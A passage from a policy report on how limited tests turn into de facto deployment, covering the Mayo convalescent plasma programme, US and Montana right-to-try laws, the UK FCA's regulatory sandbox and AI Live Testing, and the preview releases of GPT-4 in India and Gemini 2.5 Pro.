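The Mayo Clinic agreed the higher targets with the FDA and BARDA, so this was not scope creep in the strict sense. Unlike with the triage tool, someone made a new decision to continue. But that decision didn't make the programme better at showing whether plasma worked. If anything, the programme became worse at it, because the organisers shortened the data forms as infections surged so that hospitals could keep up. They ended up with information on pre-existing conditions for only about 44,000 patients.

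Covid researchers disagree about what kind of activity the programme was. Senefeld and colleagues say its main objective was to provide access. *Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)*, the protocol for a randomised trial of plasma, describes safety and effectiveness as secondary aims of the programme. But *Cardiac Troponin T Elevation Predicts Mortality in Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, a later paper using the programme's data, calls the programme a "pragmatic clinical trial" designed to find out whether plasma was safe and reduced deaths.

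The plasma program did produce useful evidence on safety. Doctors reported 597 serious reactions related to plasma, in fewer than 1% of transfusions. Effectiveness was much harder to judge. Of the patients enrolled in April, 36% died within 30 days, compared with 22% of those enrolled in August. Both groups received plasma, so it could not explain the drop. Perhaps doctors had become better at treating Covid-19, or later patients were less ill when they enrolled. Changes of this size could easily hide a modest benefit from plasma or create the appearance of one.

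Because there was no control group, the researchers compared patients whose donated plasma had high, medium or low levels of antibodies. Among 3,082 patients who had received a single unit, those given more antibodies were less likely to die. Laboratories measured the levels afterwards, so doctors could not have picked the best plasma for the healthiest patients. But every patient had received plasma, so the result could mean that high-antibody plasma helped, that low-antibody plasma did harm, or that the groups differed in some other way.

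On 23 August 2020 the FDA issued an emergency use authorisation that allowed doctors to give plasma without enrolling patients in a study or programme. Senefeld and colleagues describe the access programme's findings as an important part of the evidence for that decision. The programme therefore helped make plasma more widely available, with fewer records kept than before, even though it could not show whether plasma worked.

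#### Did the programme slow the randomised trials?

As with ddI, the objection is that doctors who believed in plasma had little reason to offer patients a randomised trial, where they might not get it, when every patient in the Mayo programme was supposed to.

The organisers replied that the pandemic was already delaying many plasma trials, that only a few institutions were running them, and that most of the patients treated could otherwise have got plasma only through individual emergency requests. They had also designed the programme for hospitals that were not already in a trial or could not support one, and had sent data continuously to the FDA so that it could check whether the programme still met the rules.

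This defence is strong for a small rural hospital but less convincing for the programme as a whole. About 95% of patients were in metropolitan areas, and 54% were in hospitals affiliated with a university. Many of those hospitals could probably have joined a simple randomised trial if someone had organised one on the same scale. The FDA was also poorly placed to judge whether the programme was interfering with trials, since it had supported the programme and agreed to its expansion. Even so, the enrolment figures alone cannot show how many patients the trials lost.

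Britain's RECOVERY trial, which published its plasma results in 2021, had the control group that the Mayo programme lacked. It randomly assigned about 11,500 hospital patients to usual care alone or usual care with high-antibody plasma. In both groups, 24% died within 28 days. The result does not rule out a benefit for people treated earlier or for those with weak immune systems. But the trial showed that plasma did not reduce deaths among typical hospital patients, a much clearer answer than the American programme gave with about nine times as many patients.

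### How common are programmes like these?

In fiscal year 2023, the latest year in its tables, the FDA received 2,398 requests for expanded access to drugs and biological products such as plasma. It allowed 2,362 of them, or 98.5%. Of the requests, 2,342 were for individual patients. The FDA allowed 35 of the 41 requests for intermediate-size groups and 13 of the 15 for widespread treatment.

The FDA sees only the requests that companies are willing to support, so its high approval rate may not mean that it would agree to everything. GAO's *Investigational New Drugs* (2017), a report by Congress's audit office, notes that little is known about how many requests manufacturers refuse before they reach the agency. The FDA can't force manufacturers to supply a drug, and neither can the right-to-try laws, which let some patients bypass the agency.

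The FDA does sometimes refuse large numbers of individual requests. In the 2018 fiscal year, doctors sent its biological products centre many requests for the same product. According to FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data Archive*, the agency refused them because it concluded that the risks were unreasonable or that it had too little information to judge them. Without such refusals, individual requests could add up to a large programme that nobody had assessed as a whole.

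Counting requests is a poor way to look for creep, however, because a programme for 20,000 people counts the same as a request for one. In fiscal year 2020, 99% of requests were for individual patients, yet the Mayo programme alone enrolled about 11 times as many people as those requests covered. The FDA's tables do not show how many patients each group programme treats, so the 13 widespread programmes it allowed in 2023 could involve a few hundred people or many thousands.

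FDA staff have also studied whether expanded access harms drug development. Slides from the US National Academies summarise the main study, by Jarow and colleagues (2016), which covered more than 10,000 requests over about ten years. Of 1,033 commercial drug programmes, the FDA had fully or partly halted only two because of a serious adverse event in an expanded access patient. *FDA Pushes Sponsors to Expand Treatment Access After Successful Trials* (2019), from the Association of Clinical Research Professionals, reports that both halts followed the death of a cancer patient shortly after an infusion and that both were later resolved.

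This should reassure companies that refuse requests because they fear one death could end a drug's development. It is much weaker evidence that programmes stay within their original purpose, because a programme can grow far beyond that purpose without a death that leads the FDA to halt anything, especially when its patients are so ill that doctors can't easily tell a side effect from the disease.

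Expanded access also doesn't reliably predict which drugs will reach the market. Mezher (2017), in *30 Percent of Drugs Used in Expanded Access Programs are Later Approved*, reports on another study by FDA officials, which identified 408 drugs that doctors had requested for individual patients between 2010 and 2014. By September 2015, the FDA had approved 122 of them for at least one use. Those 122 drugs accounted for almost two-thirds of the requests the FDA had allowed, but many patients had still received drugs that had not reached the market, and some of those drugs never would.

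Large programmes make up a very small share of expanded access requests. A request for one named patient is unlikely to turn into ordinary treatment by itself, because it usually covers a single course of the drug and someone has to report to the FDA at the end. But when a group programme grows, it can expose more people than years of individual requests.

### What the largest cases had in common

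Enrolment was open or nearly open. Richardson-Merrell supplied thalidomide to any willing doctor, and the Mayo Clinic accepted any licensed doctor. The ddI programme had stricter conditions for patients, but a great many people with AIDS met them.

None of the three programmes had a control group, which made them easier to join but made it hard to tell from them whether the treatments worked. For ddI, separate trials provided that comparison. Plasma was authorised months before the RECOVERY trial reported its results. A large access programme is therefore much less worrying when a good trial is recruiting at the same time, as long as the programme does not take patients or drug supply from the trial.

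Public pressure drove the growth in use of ddI and plasma. Patients were dying, there were few alternatives, and officials wanted to be seen to help. With thalidomide, the pressure came from a manufacturer preparing to sell the drug, and hardly anyone outside the company was demanding it. In all three cases, someone with influence wanted more people to have the treatment, whatever the test had shown so far.

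None of the three cases kept to a fixed limit on patient numbers. Thalidomide had no limit, and the ddI programme restricted who could join but not how many. The plasma programme started with a limit, but it enrolled more than 5,000 patients in its first month, and the bodies that could have enforced the limit raised it instead.

These three cases were chosen because they grew, so they cannot prove that these features caused the growth. Other programmes may have had all of them and stayed small. But the plasma case suggests a better way to use a limit. When the Mayo Clinic asked to go beyond 5,000 patients, the FDA could have agreed on condition that the clinic randomise the next group. About a quarter of patients were dying, and a trial of roughly 6,300 people would have had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 25% to 22%. Some patients would have refused to take part,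 and hospitals under strain would have found a trial harder than filling in a short form. Still, the programme enrolled more than 6,300 people in its first four weeks.

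## What changed under right-to-try laws?

Right-to-try laws let some patients take an unapproved drug without the FDA's permission. The federal version, passed in 2018, has had little visible effect, because few companies have supplied drugs under it. The laws themselves have changed more. The first ones covered dying people, but Montana's now also covers healthy people and lets companies sell them unapproved drugs at a profit.

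According to Science-Based Medicine, a medical website that has opposed these laws for over a decade, the campaign began in 2012. Executives from Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a for-profit hospital chain, approached the Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the two came to agree that expanded access was too cumbersome. Goldwater then wrote a model bill for state legislatures. In 2017, 37 states had right-to-try laws (*FDA struggles to react to 'right to try' laws*, Pharmaceutical Commerce). But states cannot waive federal drug law, so only Congress could take the FDA out of the decision.

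### What the 2018 Act removed

To qualify under the U.S. Congress's *Right to Try Act of 2017* (2018), a patient must have a life-threatening disease, have exhausted the approved treatments and be unable to join a trial of the drug. A doctor must certify the last two conditions, and the manufacturer may not pay the doctor directly for doing so. The patient or a legal representative must also consent in writing.

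The drug must have completed phase 1 and must not have FDA approval for any use. Its maker must either have applied for approval or be testing it in a trial meant to provide the main evidence that it works. Eligibility ends if the maker abandons the drug or the FDA places it on clinical hold, so access still depends on the approval process.

The Act's eligibility rules cover fewer patients and drugs than those for expanded access, which also includes people with serious diseases that are not life-threatening and sometimes drugs that have not finished phase 1. The main difference is that nobody outside the company and the doctor's office has to agree to the treatment. The Act exempts the treatment from most of the FDA's rules on investigational drugs and from its rules on consent and ethics boards. It keeps the rules on labelling, the ban on promoting the drug and the limit on charges.

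| | Expanded access | Right to Try Act |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's role | Can refuse any request | Gives no permission and receives a yearly summary |
| Ethics board | Reviews the treatment | Has no required role |
| Effect on trials | The FDA must find that supplying the drug will not interfere with them | A doctor certifies that the patient cannot join one |
| Number of patients | The FDA expects more evidence for larger groups | No limit, and no extra evidence for larger numbers |
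| Charges | Direct costs, with the FDA's permission; group programmes can add monitoring and administrative costs | Direct costs only |
| Liability | No special protection | Full protection for manufacturers; protection for doctors unless they are reckless, grossly negligent or do deliberate wrong |
| Reporting | The doctor reports side effects and, for a single patient, sends a summary at the end | The company reports doses, patients, uses and known serious adverse events once a year |
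| Duty to supply the drug | None | None |

A manufacturer keeps its legal protection only if it supplies the drug as the Act requires, but the protection applies even if the manufacturer is negligent. The Act also protects companies and doctors from lawsuits over a decision not to provide a drug.

The Act does not limit how many patients a company can supply, so use of an unapproved drug could have expanded greatly. The same terms would apply however many patients the company supplied, and the FDA might learn the total only from the next annual summary. There is no sign that any company has expanded supply in this way. Companies have little to gain from doing so because they cannot profit from the drug or promote it.

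### How often companies have used it

The FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) settled what companies had to report and when, more than four years after the act became law. The agency's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for May 2018 through 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. That makes 21, or fewer if the same drug appears in more than one period.

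The table does not show how many patients took these drugs, although the Act requires companies to give the FDA that number. President Trump has repeatedly said that the law saved thousands of lives. FactCheck.org investigated his claim in *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (2026). The White House supplied no figures, the FDA did not answer a request for patient numbers, and the Goldwater Institute said that privacy laws prevented it from tracking use. Alison Bateman-House, who co-chairs New York University's working group on compassionate use, called the claim a "gross misestimate". Publishing a national total would settle much of this argument with little risk to any patient's privacy.

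Few counts exist of patients treated under right-to-try laws. The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for states' rights, says at least 78 people in Texas received an experimental cancer treatment under that state's law before the federal law existed. Even if this is right, the number is small compared with expanded access, under which the FDA allowed 17,806 single-patient requests in fiscal years 2019 to 2023.

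Doctors have shown more interest than the drug count suggests. In a survey of 238 community oncologists cited by FactCheck.org, 14%, or about 33 doctors, had attempted to use right to try, while 46% had attempted expanded access. Some of these attempts presumably ended without treatment because the company refused.

### Why use stayed low

Right to try removed an obstacle that had stopped very few people. Over those same five years, the FDA received 17,964 single-patient requests and turned down only 158, about 32 a year. Even if every refused patient had qualified under the Act and found a willing company, right to try would have been a minor route. The FDA also handled even non-emergency requests in a median of four days, according to 2016 written testimony by Peter Lurie, then an official at the agency.

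The Act did nothing about companies' refusals to provide drugs, which the approval rate leaves out. Lurie, who has since left the FDA, told FactCheck.org that companies are "more likely to say no than the FDA, by far".

Companies have several reasons to refuse a patient's request. They have to make extra doses or take them from stock meant for trials, and they can recover no more than their direct costs. Goldwater's model bill also did not require insurers to pay, so if a company did charge, few patients might be able to afford the drug.

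A company willing to supply a drug still has reasons to prefer expanded access. Bateman-House points out that it gains little by avoiding the FDA now, because it will eventually need the agency's approval to sell the drug. The FDA also holds confidential results from trials and from other patients' treatment that the doctor may not know about, and it can require changes to a treatment plan because of them. Johnson & Johnson gives this as a reason for insisting on FDA oversight.

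Many doctors oppose right-to-try laws. The American Society of Clinical Oncology opposes them because it says they remove important protections without improving access. Bypassing the FDA also saves doctors little work, since the simplified form for expanded access takes about 45 minutes to complete.

Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supported the federal Act and now says it failed. But he credits the campaign with making expanded access better known and pushing the FDA to simplify its application. Bateman-House agrees about the publicity but adds that any patients who benefited got something "they had had access to all along". Requests for expanded access rose after 2018, which fits this account, but part of the increase came from the many requests for convalescent plasma in 2020.

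### From dying patients to paying customers

Supporters responded to the low numbers by seeking broader laws. Among other things, they wanted to include individualised treatments, which a laboratory designs for a single patient, for instance to correct a very rare mutation. Requiring these treatments to complete phase 1 makes little sense, because there may never be enough patients for a trial. The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025), a report from a Montana news site, notes that several states have gone beyond the federal law, following a model that experts call "Right to Try 2.0".

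In June 2026 Representative Andy Biggs introduced a similar federal bill, the Right to Try for Individualized Treatments Act, and Senator Ron Johnson introduced a companion bill (Rossmann 2026, *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill*). It would expand the kinds of treatment covered and also the group of patients, by including those with "severely debilitating" diseases as well as life-threatening ones. Riley (2026), in *We saved our daughter overseas*, argues for the change as a parent who had to take a child to another continent for treatment. Her case is strong because waiting for a large trial is pointless if no such trial can happen. It is a weaker argument for removing the FDA from the process, since the agency can already consider a request for one patient.

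Montana has gone much further. Its first right-to-try law, in 2015, was for people with terminal illnesses, but in 2023 the state opened it to all patients. State senator Ken Bogner, who backed the change, later said he wanted to focus "more on preventative medicine". A group that lobbies for longer healthy lifespans put him in touch with people who helped draft the bill.

In 2025 Bogner introduced a second bill, to license clinics that specialise in experimental treatments. It passed the Senate easily, but the House voted it down, revived it and then passed it by a single vote. The Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) made several changes to the existing law:

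- A treatment no longer has to be in an active FDA-approved trial. It must have completed phase 1, but it can then qualify through safety evidence from a "qualified medical institution", which may be abroad.
- Companies and clinics can agree any price with the patient. The old law let them charge only the costs of the drug or of making it.
- The patient can seek "desired health outcomes" and need not be suffering from a disease.
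- Clinics must spend 2% of their net profits on free treatment for Montana residents or pay the money into a fund for health insurance premiums.

The law doesn't limit the number of patients or set a deadline for a treatment to be approved or withdrawn. A company that has finished phase 1 could in principle sell its drug in Montana for years without starting phase 2.

### Montana's rules and first approval

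Montana's detailed rules took effect on 25 July 2026. The Montana Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026) bars clinics from treating anyone until a review board has approved the treatment. The board needs at least five members, including a doctor licensed in Montana, a researcher who knows clinical outcome data and an ethicist. It must meet monthly and publish a summary of safety and treatment outcomes at least once a year. Clinics must report serious adverse events to the state within five days.

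This is more review than the federal Act requires, but each clinic sets up or hires its own board. Board members cannot have a financial interest in the clinic, though the department does not count ordinary payment for board work as a financial interest. Science-Based Medicine describes the first board as mostly unobjectionable and raises more concern about later ones, since other groups are free to form their own. A company that one board turned down could presumably try another.

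In its replies to public comments, the department declined to require the kind of ethics review that trials need, because clinics "do not administer clinical trials". It refused to make clinics coordinate with companies running FDA trials of the same treatment, and it saw no need to train staff in trial standards, because they would not be producing trial data. It also declined to set advertising standards, which it considered outside the scope of the rules.

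So although Montana calls the treatments experimental, the clinics will supply them for ordinary use. This is deployment before approval, and it came from an open decision by the legislature rather than the gradual expansion of a test.

Companies have started to apply. In late July, Hamzelou (2026) reported in *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* that an application to the first review board cost $12,500 and that the first clinic would probably open around the end of the year. In September, MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026) reported the first approval. Niklas Anzinger, an investor involved in the scheme, expected at least ten submissions over the following year. By early December, there was no public sign of a licensed clinic treating patients.

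Federal law may still block treatments that Montana allows. The law firm Goodwin (2026) suggests that Montana is testing the FDA's traditional role as gatekeeper. The 2018 Act lifts the federal ban on unapproved drugs only when the patient has a life-threatening disease and the drug is on its way to approval. A healthy customer who wants to live longer does not qualify. The effect of Montana's law therefore depends largely on whether the FDA enforces the federal rules against the clinics or their suppliers.

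### Does patient choice justify these laws?

The main argument for right to try is that a dying person should be free to decide which risks to take. The patient suffers the consequences if the drug fails or if an official delays it. In a statement attached to the 2018 Act, the Senate said that the Act "only expands the scope of individual liberty and agency among patients".

Low use does not refute this argument, because a freedom can be worth having even if few people use it. But the figures do undermine the claim that the FDA was what kept most dying patients from getting a drug. The Senate also stated that the Act creates no positive right, so a company can refuse a patient's request.

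If the FDA knows from confidential data that a drug has harmed similar patients, a patient who bypasses the agency may be consenting without knowing the most important fact. Some of the FDA's 158 refusals may have been cases of this kind, and the Act would make the most difference where the FDA would have refused.

The critics' fears have not come true on a large scale either. Few companies have used the Act, which limits the harm it can have done. But this does not show that right to try is safe, because the FDA's public table includes neither patient numbers nor adverse events.

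The case for choice is weaker in Montana. A phase 1 trial can involve as few as ten healthy people. If a drug seriously harmed one person in ten, there would be about a 35% chance that no one in a trial of that size would be seriously harmed. By the FDA's figures, about one in eleven drugs that complete phase 1 also clear phases 2 and 3. Someone with months to live might reasonably accept those odds, but a healthy person has far more to lose and can usually wait for better evidence. Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor who studies drug regulation, has said he would be concerned about the sale of unproven treatments without FDA oversight.

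Matt Kaeberlein, a longevity researcher on the first review board, replies that people already travel abroad or go to unregulated clinics for such treatments, and that Montana offers them independent review, doctors and systematic data collection. He may well be right about those people. But a legal US clinic that can set its own prices will probably also attract customers who would not have gone to Honduras for an injection.

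Kaeberlein also sees the freedom to set prices as an advantage, because it gives companies "a business model" they may be willing to use. This freedom is probably the most important difference from the federal Act, under which companies could not make a profit and mostly stayed away. Of two companies interested in Montana, one plans to sell its drugs at cost. The head of the other would prefer a market price, and hinted that it could be high. The median price of new drugs for rare diseases was recently $218,872.

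## What did the UK financial sandbox lead to?

Since 2016, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, has run a regulatory sandbox that lets companies try new products on real customers. The FCA usually limits these tests to a small number of customers and about six months, whereas Montana lets clinics sell unapproved treatments without either kind of limit.

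About nine in ten firms that completed a test continued towards launching their product. The FCA's main reports on the scheme describe no test that outgrew its limits, but they don't count breaches or harmed customers, so some tests could have outgrown their limits without appearing in the reports.

### How a sandbox test works

The FCA's plan for the scheme, *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), proposed authorising start-ups only for the test. Until then, a company needed authorisation before it could offer a regulated service to anyone, so it had to pay for a full application before it knew whether customers wanted the product.

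In a 2022 guide, the FCA set five conditions for entry. The product must be meant for the UK financial market, be genuinely new and be likely to benefit consumers. The firm must also need the sandbox's help and be ready to test. Being ready generally means having built a version of the product, signed up partners, hired the core team and raised the money for the test. The sandbox excludes tests that involve accepting deposits, underwriting insurance or running certain trading venues.

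An accepted firm that needs a licence applies for a restricted authorisation, which covers only the agreed test. The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) explains that the restrictions are legally binding and can limit the number or type of customers. Under the current process in the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a test normally lasts about six months, though a complex one may take longer, and the firm must send a final report within three months of finishing. To carry on without the restrictions, the firm must apply for a "variation of permission".

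If a sandbox test ends without a decision, the restrictions stay in the firm's licence. The firm would breach that licence by taking on more customers than the restrictions allow, so it can't grow past that limit until the FCA has looked at it again. At the triage hospital, by contrast, the tool kept spreading because nobody made a decision.

This protection is weaker for established firms. A bank that already holds the permissions it needs can test without a restricted authorisation, so the limits on its test come from the plan it agrees with the FCA. By April 2019, 41 firms had obtained a restricted authorisation or a change to their permissions, while 110 tests were finished, under way or in preparation.

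The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page lists several other tools. The FCA can explain how it would interpret a rule in a particular test. It can also waive or modify one of its own rules if the rule is too burdensome, but it can't waive national or international law. If neither option is suitable, it can promise in writing not to take disciplinary action over the test. That promise lasts only as long as the test and does not limit what the firm owes its customers.

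Under the FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters*, a testing plan should set out how long the test will run, a limit on customers or transactions, how success will be measured, and an exit strategy. Customers who join by informed consent should also learn what compensation they could get, including if the firm fails.

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes how the FCA adds safeguards to suit each test. One firm promised to sell customers' homes within 90 days or lend them 95% of the home's value without interest, so the FCA made it hold extra capital to cover any such loans. Companies that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Firms testing automated financial advice usually had a qualified adviser check the software's recommendations. In one such test, customers received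 the advice immediately, with a warning not to act on it until a second message confirmed that it was suitable. Every firm also needed an exit plan for closing the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible.

These safeguards suit finance because a firm can often repay what a customer has lost, such as a missing transfer. Money can't give a heart patient back the three hours he spent waiting. But some financial harm is slow to appear. A customer who gets bad pension advice in a six-month test might not discover the mistake for 20 years.

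### How many firms got through?

The FCA's success rates apply to different groups of firms. The table draws on the 2017 and 2019 reports and the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, a review of its innovation services. A cohort is one intake of firms. Counts marked "about" are estimates based on the FCA's rounded percentages.

| Outcome | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 629 applications up to the end of 2023 | 172 (27%) |
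| Tested, or were still testing in October 2017 | 50 firms accepted in the first two cohorts, from 146 applications | 41 (82%) |
| Completed the test | 24 firms accepted in the first cohort | 75%, or about 18 |
| Were heading for a wider launch | First-cohort firms that completed the test | About 90%, or about 16 |
| Continued with the product straight after the test | 47 firms that had completed a test by April 2019 | About 90%, or about 42 |
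| Were still active in the UK about two years later | First-cohort firms | 76%, against 57% of rejected applicants |

The first cohort had 69 applicants. About 16 firms were heading for a launch, which was 90% of those that finished testing, 67% of those accepted and 23% of those that applied. The 90% figure excludes every firm that the FCA turned away or that never completed a test. The 16 include firms that were "continuing toward" a launch, some of which may never have launched.

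Some of the missing firms were only delayed. Ellis reported in *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox* that six of the 24 would start testing with the second cohort. Nine of the 50 firms accepted in the first two cohorts were unable to test, for reasons that included failing to reach agreements with partners. Some banks also refused to open accounts for sandbox firms, especially those using the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies.

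Accepted firms dropped out more often in some fields than in others. Over the decade to 2023, only 25% of those working on fund tokenisation, which puts shares in investment funds on a digital ledger, tested their product, compared with 36% in retail lending and 67% among firms trying to reach people whom banks serve badly.

The sandbox has also become harder to enter. In the year to March 2026 it received 142 applications and accepted 14, according to the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026). The year before, it accepted 16 of 52. The FCA's figures imply a little over 200 acceptances in ten years, so the scheme is small for the attention it has had.

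There is less information on licences. In 2017 the FCA reported that most firms with a restricted authorisation had gone on to get a full one, but it gave no number and did not say what had happened to the rest. In 2019 it estimated that firms it had supported got a decision on their applications about 40% faster than usual. That estimate does not count the weeks of help that sandbox firms get before they apply.

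### Did the sandbox help firms raise money?

The most careful study of the sandbox, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), looked at investment. Of the 118 firms in the first five cohorts, 106 appeared in a database of investment deals. After excluding large companies and firms with missing information, the study followed 56 start-ups from 2014 to mid-2019.

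The firms entered the sandbox at different times between late 2016 and 2019, so the researchers could compare firms already in it with firms that would enter later. This is fairer than comparing them with companies the FCA never chose. The researchers also adjusted for fixed differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms at the same time.

In the two years after entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital than firms that had yet to enter, or roughly $700,000 for a deal of average size. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points from an average of 6.1%, an increase of about half. This second result is easier to interpret because firms raised nothing in most quarters, and a percentage increase from zero has no clear meaning. The researchers report that their results held up under other methods of handling the zeros.

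As a check, Cornelli and colleagues matched 54 of the sandbox firms with 158 firms that had never entered, based on age, location, industry, stage of business and the chief executive's gender. The increase in capital was again about 15%. By early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating, compared with 60% of the matched firms.

The gains were larger for small and young firms, and for money from foreign or first-time investors. They were smaller when the chief executive had a background in financial law. This pattern suggests the sandbox reassured investors who knew little about a firm and helped managers unfamiliar with the rules.

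However, the FCA selects firms partly for the quality of their products, and the researchers could not match firms on that quality. A firm might also delay raising money until the FCA has accepted it, in which case some of the increase would be investment that was coming anyway.

The study is good evidence that the sandbox made it easier for new firms to raise money, which was one of its aims. The study did not measure whether customers were better off, and says it was too early to do so.

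### Why did so many firms launch?

One explanation for the 90% is that the FCA picked good firms and the test made them better. The FCA turns away most applicants, and about a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort significantly changed their business model before launch. The home-selling firm used feedback from customers to try different pricing structures and settled on a price that gave customers better value.

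Some tests also produced evidence from a comparison group, which the plasma programme never had. HSBC and a start-up called Pariti tested an app whose automatic rules helped people save. Customers who used the rules saved about 30% more than in the same month a year earlier, but only about 20% more than similar customers outside the trial. Without the comparison group, the companies would have overestimated the app's likely effect by about half.

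The other explanation is that the firms had already decided to launch and the test was the first stage. The entry conditions support this explanation, since a company that has built its product, hired a team and raised money has probably already decided to go into business. The FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance figures, confirms that the sandbox now gives priority to firms that can move quickly towards authorisation. Many firms also used their tests to gauge demand and decide what to charge. This kind of test marketing is a normal reason to join the sandbox, whereas US rules forbid drug companies to do it with unapproved drugs.

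The timing of the investment also supports this second explanation. Cornelli and colleagues found that funding was already higher in the first quarter after entry, before a six-month test could have finished. Investors were apparently responding to the FCA's acceptance of the firm rather than to the test results. The FCA now advises firms against applying if they mainly want its endorsement, which suggests that it has noticed the appeal of being accepted.

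The survival figures can't show whether the sandbox helped firms survive. Accepted firms outlasted rejected ones, but the FCA had judged them to be better, so they might have done so without any test. Choosing among borderline applicants by lottery would allow a fairer comparison, though the FCA would have to turn away some firms it might have liked to help.

Both explanations are probably right. Most firms seem to have entered the sandbox intending to launch, and the test changed their product more often than their decision to launch it. In the 2017 report, the only firm to use its exit plan did so because too few customers wanted the product. The typical sandbox product applied new technology to a familiar service, so it is reasonable that fewer failed than in drug trials, where most products fail and a 90% launch rate would be alarming. Firms that complete a test have to apply to have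 their restrictions lifted, and it would be more worrying if the FCA lifted them automatically. The two reports do not show how often the FCA refused.

### Did any test outgrow its limits?

The FCA's reports and the study by Cornelli and colleagues contain no evidence of scope creep, but neither was designed to find it. To detect it, an outsider would need to know each test's customer limit, how many customers the firm served and when the test ended. The FCA's 2017 and 2019 reports do not include this information. The FCA stated in 2017 that every test had kept to its standard safeguards, but published no data to support the claim. The reports also give no count of customers who lost money or of firms that broke the terms of a test.

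Some firms kept testing for a long time. Nivaura, which automates the issuing of bonds and similar products, took part in the first two cohorts and then helped other firms with their tests in the next two. Amplifi, which uses AI to make financial documents clearer, tested in 2022–23 and won another place in 2026, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*. Neither case meets the definition of scope creep, because the FCA made a new decision to admit the firm each time. But a firm that returned often enough could spend years in "testing", much as a vendor in the EU might by submitting one plan after another.

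Firms that used the sandbox also wanted more clarity about the end of a test, according to a survey by the consultancy Deloitte (*FCA’s regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms*, 2018). Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* reported that many of them found it the least clear stage of the process. This is a weakness because a test is most likely to turn into ordinary business at that point. However, many firms had trouble finding enough customers to test on, so unplanned growth was probably not their most pressing problem.

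The World Bank's survey covered 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions. Tests elsewhere often last longer than the FCA's six months. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the usual range for a sandbox test as three months to two years.

The Philippines went much further before the word "sandbox" was common in finance. In 2004 its central bank had no formal rules for mobile money, but it allowed pilots in which people could store and send money by phone. It watched how they worked and issued rules about five years later. It could therefore base the rules on experience, which is better than guessing in advance. But five years is ten times the length of a normal FCA test, so in duration, at least, the pilots had become de facto deployment. Once people rely on a service to pay one another, a regulator can still correct its faults but will find it very hard to close.

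The UK Government now plans to let regulators ease rules temporarily so that companies can test products in the market. It has promised time limits and the power to pause or stop a test. The FCA's experience suggests adding a published record of whether companies stayed within those limits.

### AI Live Testing

In 2025 the FCA started a separate scheme, AI Live Testing, for firms that want to use AI in financial services. The main sandbox helps a firm find out whether a new product works in the market and what permission it needs. AI Live Testing focuses on the AI system, including how to evaluate it, who is responsible for it and how to monitor it once customers are using it. The FCA and Advai, a technical partner, help the firms, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*.

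The FCA (2025) planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each and expected to start work with the first in October 2025. The first cohort includes the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander, the pensions company Scottish Widows, and three smaller firms, Gain Credit, Homeprotect and Snorkl. The uses they are testing include financial advice, debt help and complaint handling.

The second cohort began testing in the live market with real customers in April 2026. Retail Banker International (2026) lists its eight members as Barclays, Lloyds, UBS, Experian, Aereve, Coadjute, GoCardless and Palindrome. Their projects include investment guidance, credit score information, checks for money laundering and "agentic" payments, which an AI agent makes on a customer's behalf.

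Scope creep could happen far faster at a large bank than at a start-up. A start-up in the main sandbox often has a capped licence and has to work to find each customer, and both slow its growth. Barclays and Lloyds already have licences and millions of customers, so either could quickly extend a tool from a test group to everyone who uses its app. The limits in the testing plan therefore matter more for large banks.

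No evaluation has yet shown how well the scheme works. The FCA's *FS25/5* (2025) promises one for the first quarter of 2027. The FCA (2026) expects the second cohort's tests to finish by the end of 2026, so the firms will have to decide before they can read its findings whether to switch their tools off, keep them running or offer them to more customers.

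## How do AI models come into use before general release?

The developer of a general-purpose AI model has usually decided alone when people outside the company may use it, whereas a bank in the FCA's AI scheme agrees the limits of its test with a regulator. Many developers begin with a preview (a release labelled "beta", "experimental", "preview" or "early access") and later move to general release, when any customer may use the model on ordinary terms.

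The term "preview" can mean either that the public has access to an unevaluated model or that a developer has restricted access to a model because its evaluations were alarming.

### GPT-4 in India and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without first getting approval from the two companies' joint safety board, which was supposed to approve such releases. Kevin Roose reported the test in the New York Times in June 2024, based on an account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, he confirmed that Bing had run a small test with an early version of the model, and said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

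Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, adds that the company's independent directors heard about the lapse from an employee in a hallway, just after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. OpenAI later said that it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, so some people in India were probably using the model during that work.

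The test was easy to start because Bing already had users. Richardson-Merrell needed doctors to hand out thalidomide, but a search engine can send a small share of its queries to a new model by changing a setting. The safety board could not stop the test because it did not know about it.

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to developers and paying subscribers as an "experimental" model, and within days it made the model available to everyone who used its Gemini app. The app had about 350 million monthly users that month, according to figures shown at a US antitrust trial, though only some of them would have picked the new model. Google had not yet published a model card, a document describing the model's abilities, test results and risks.

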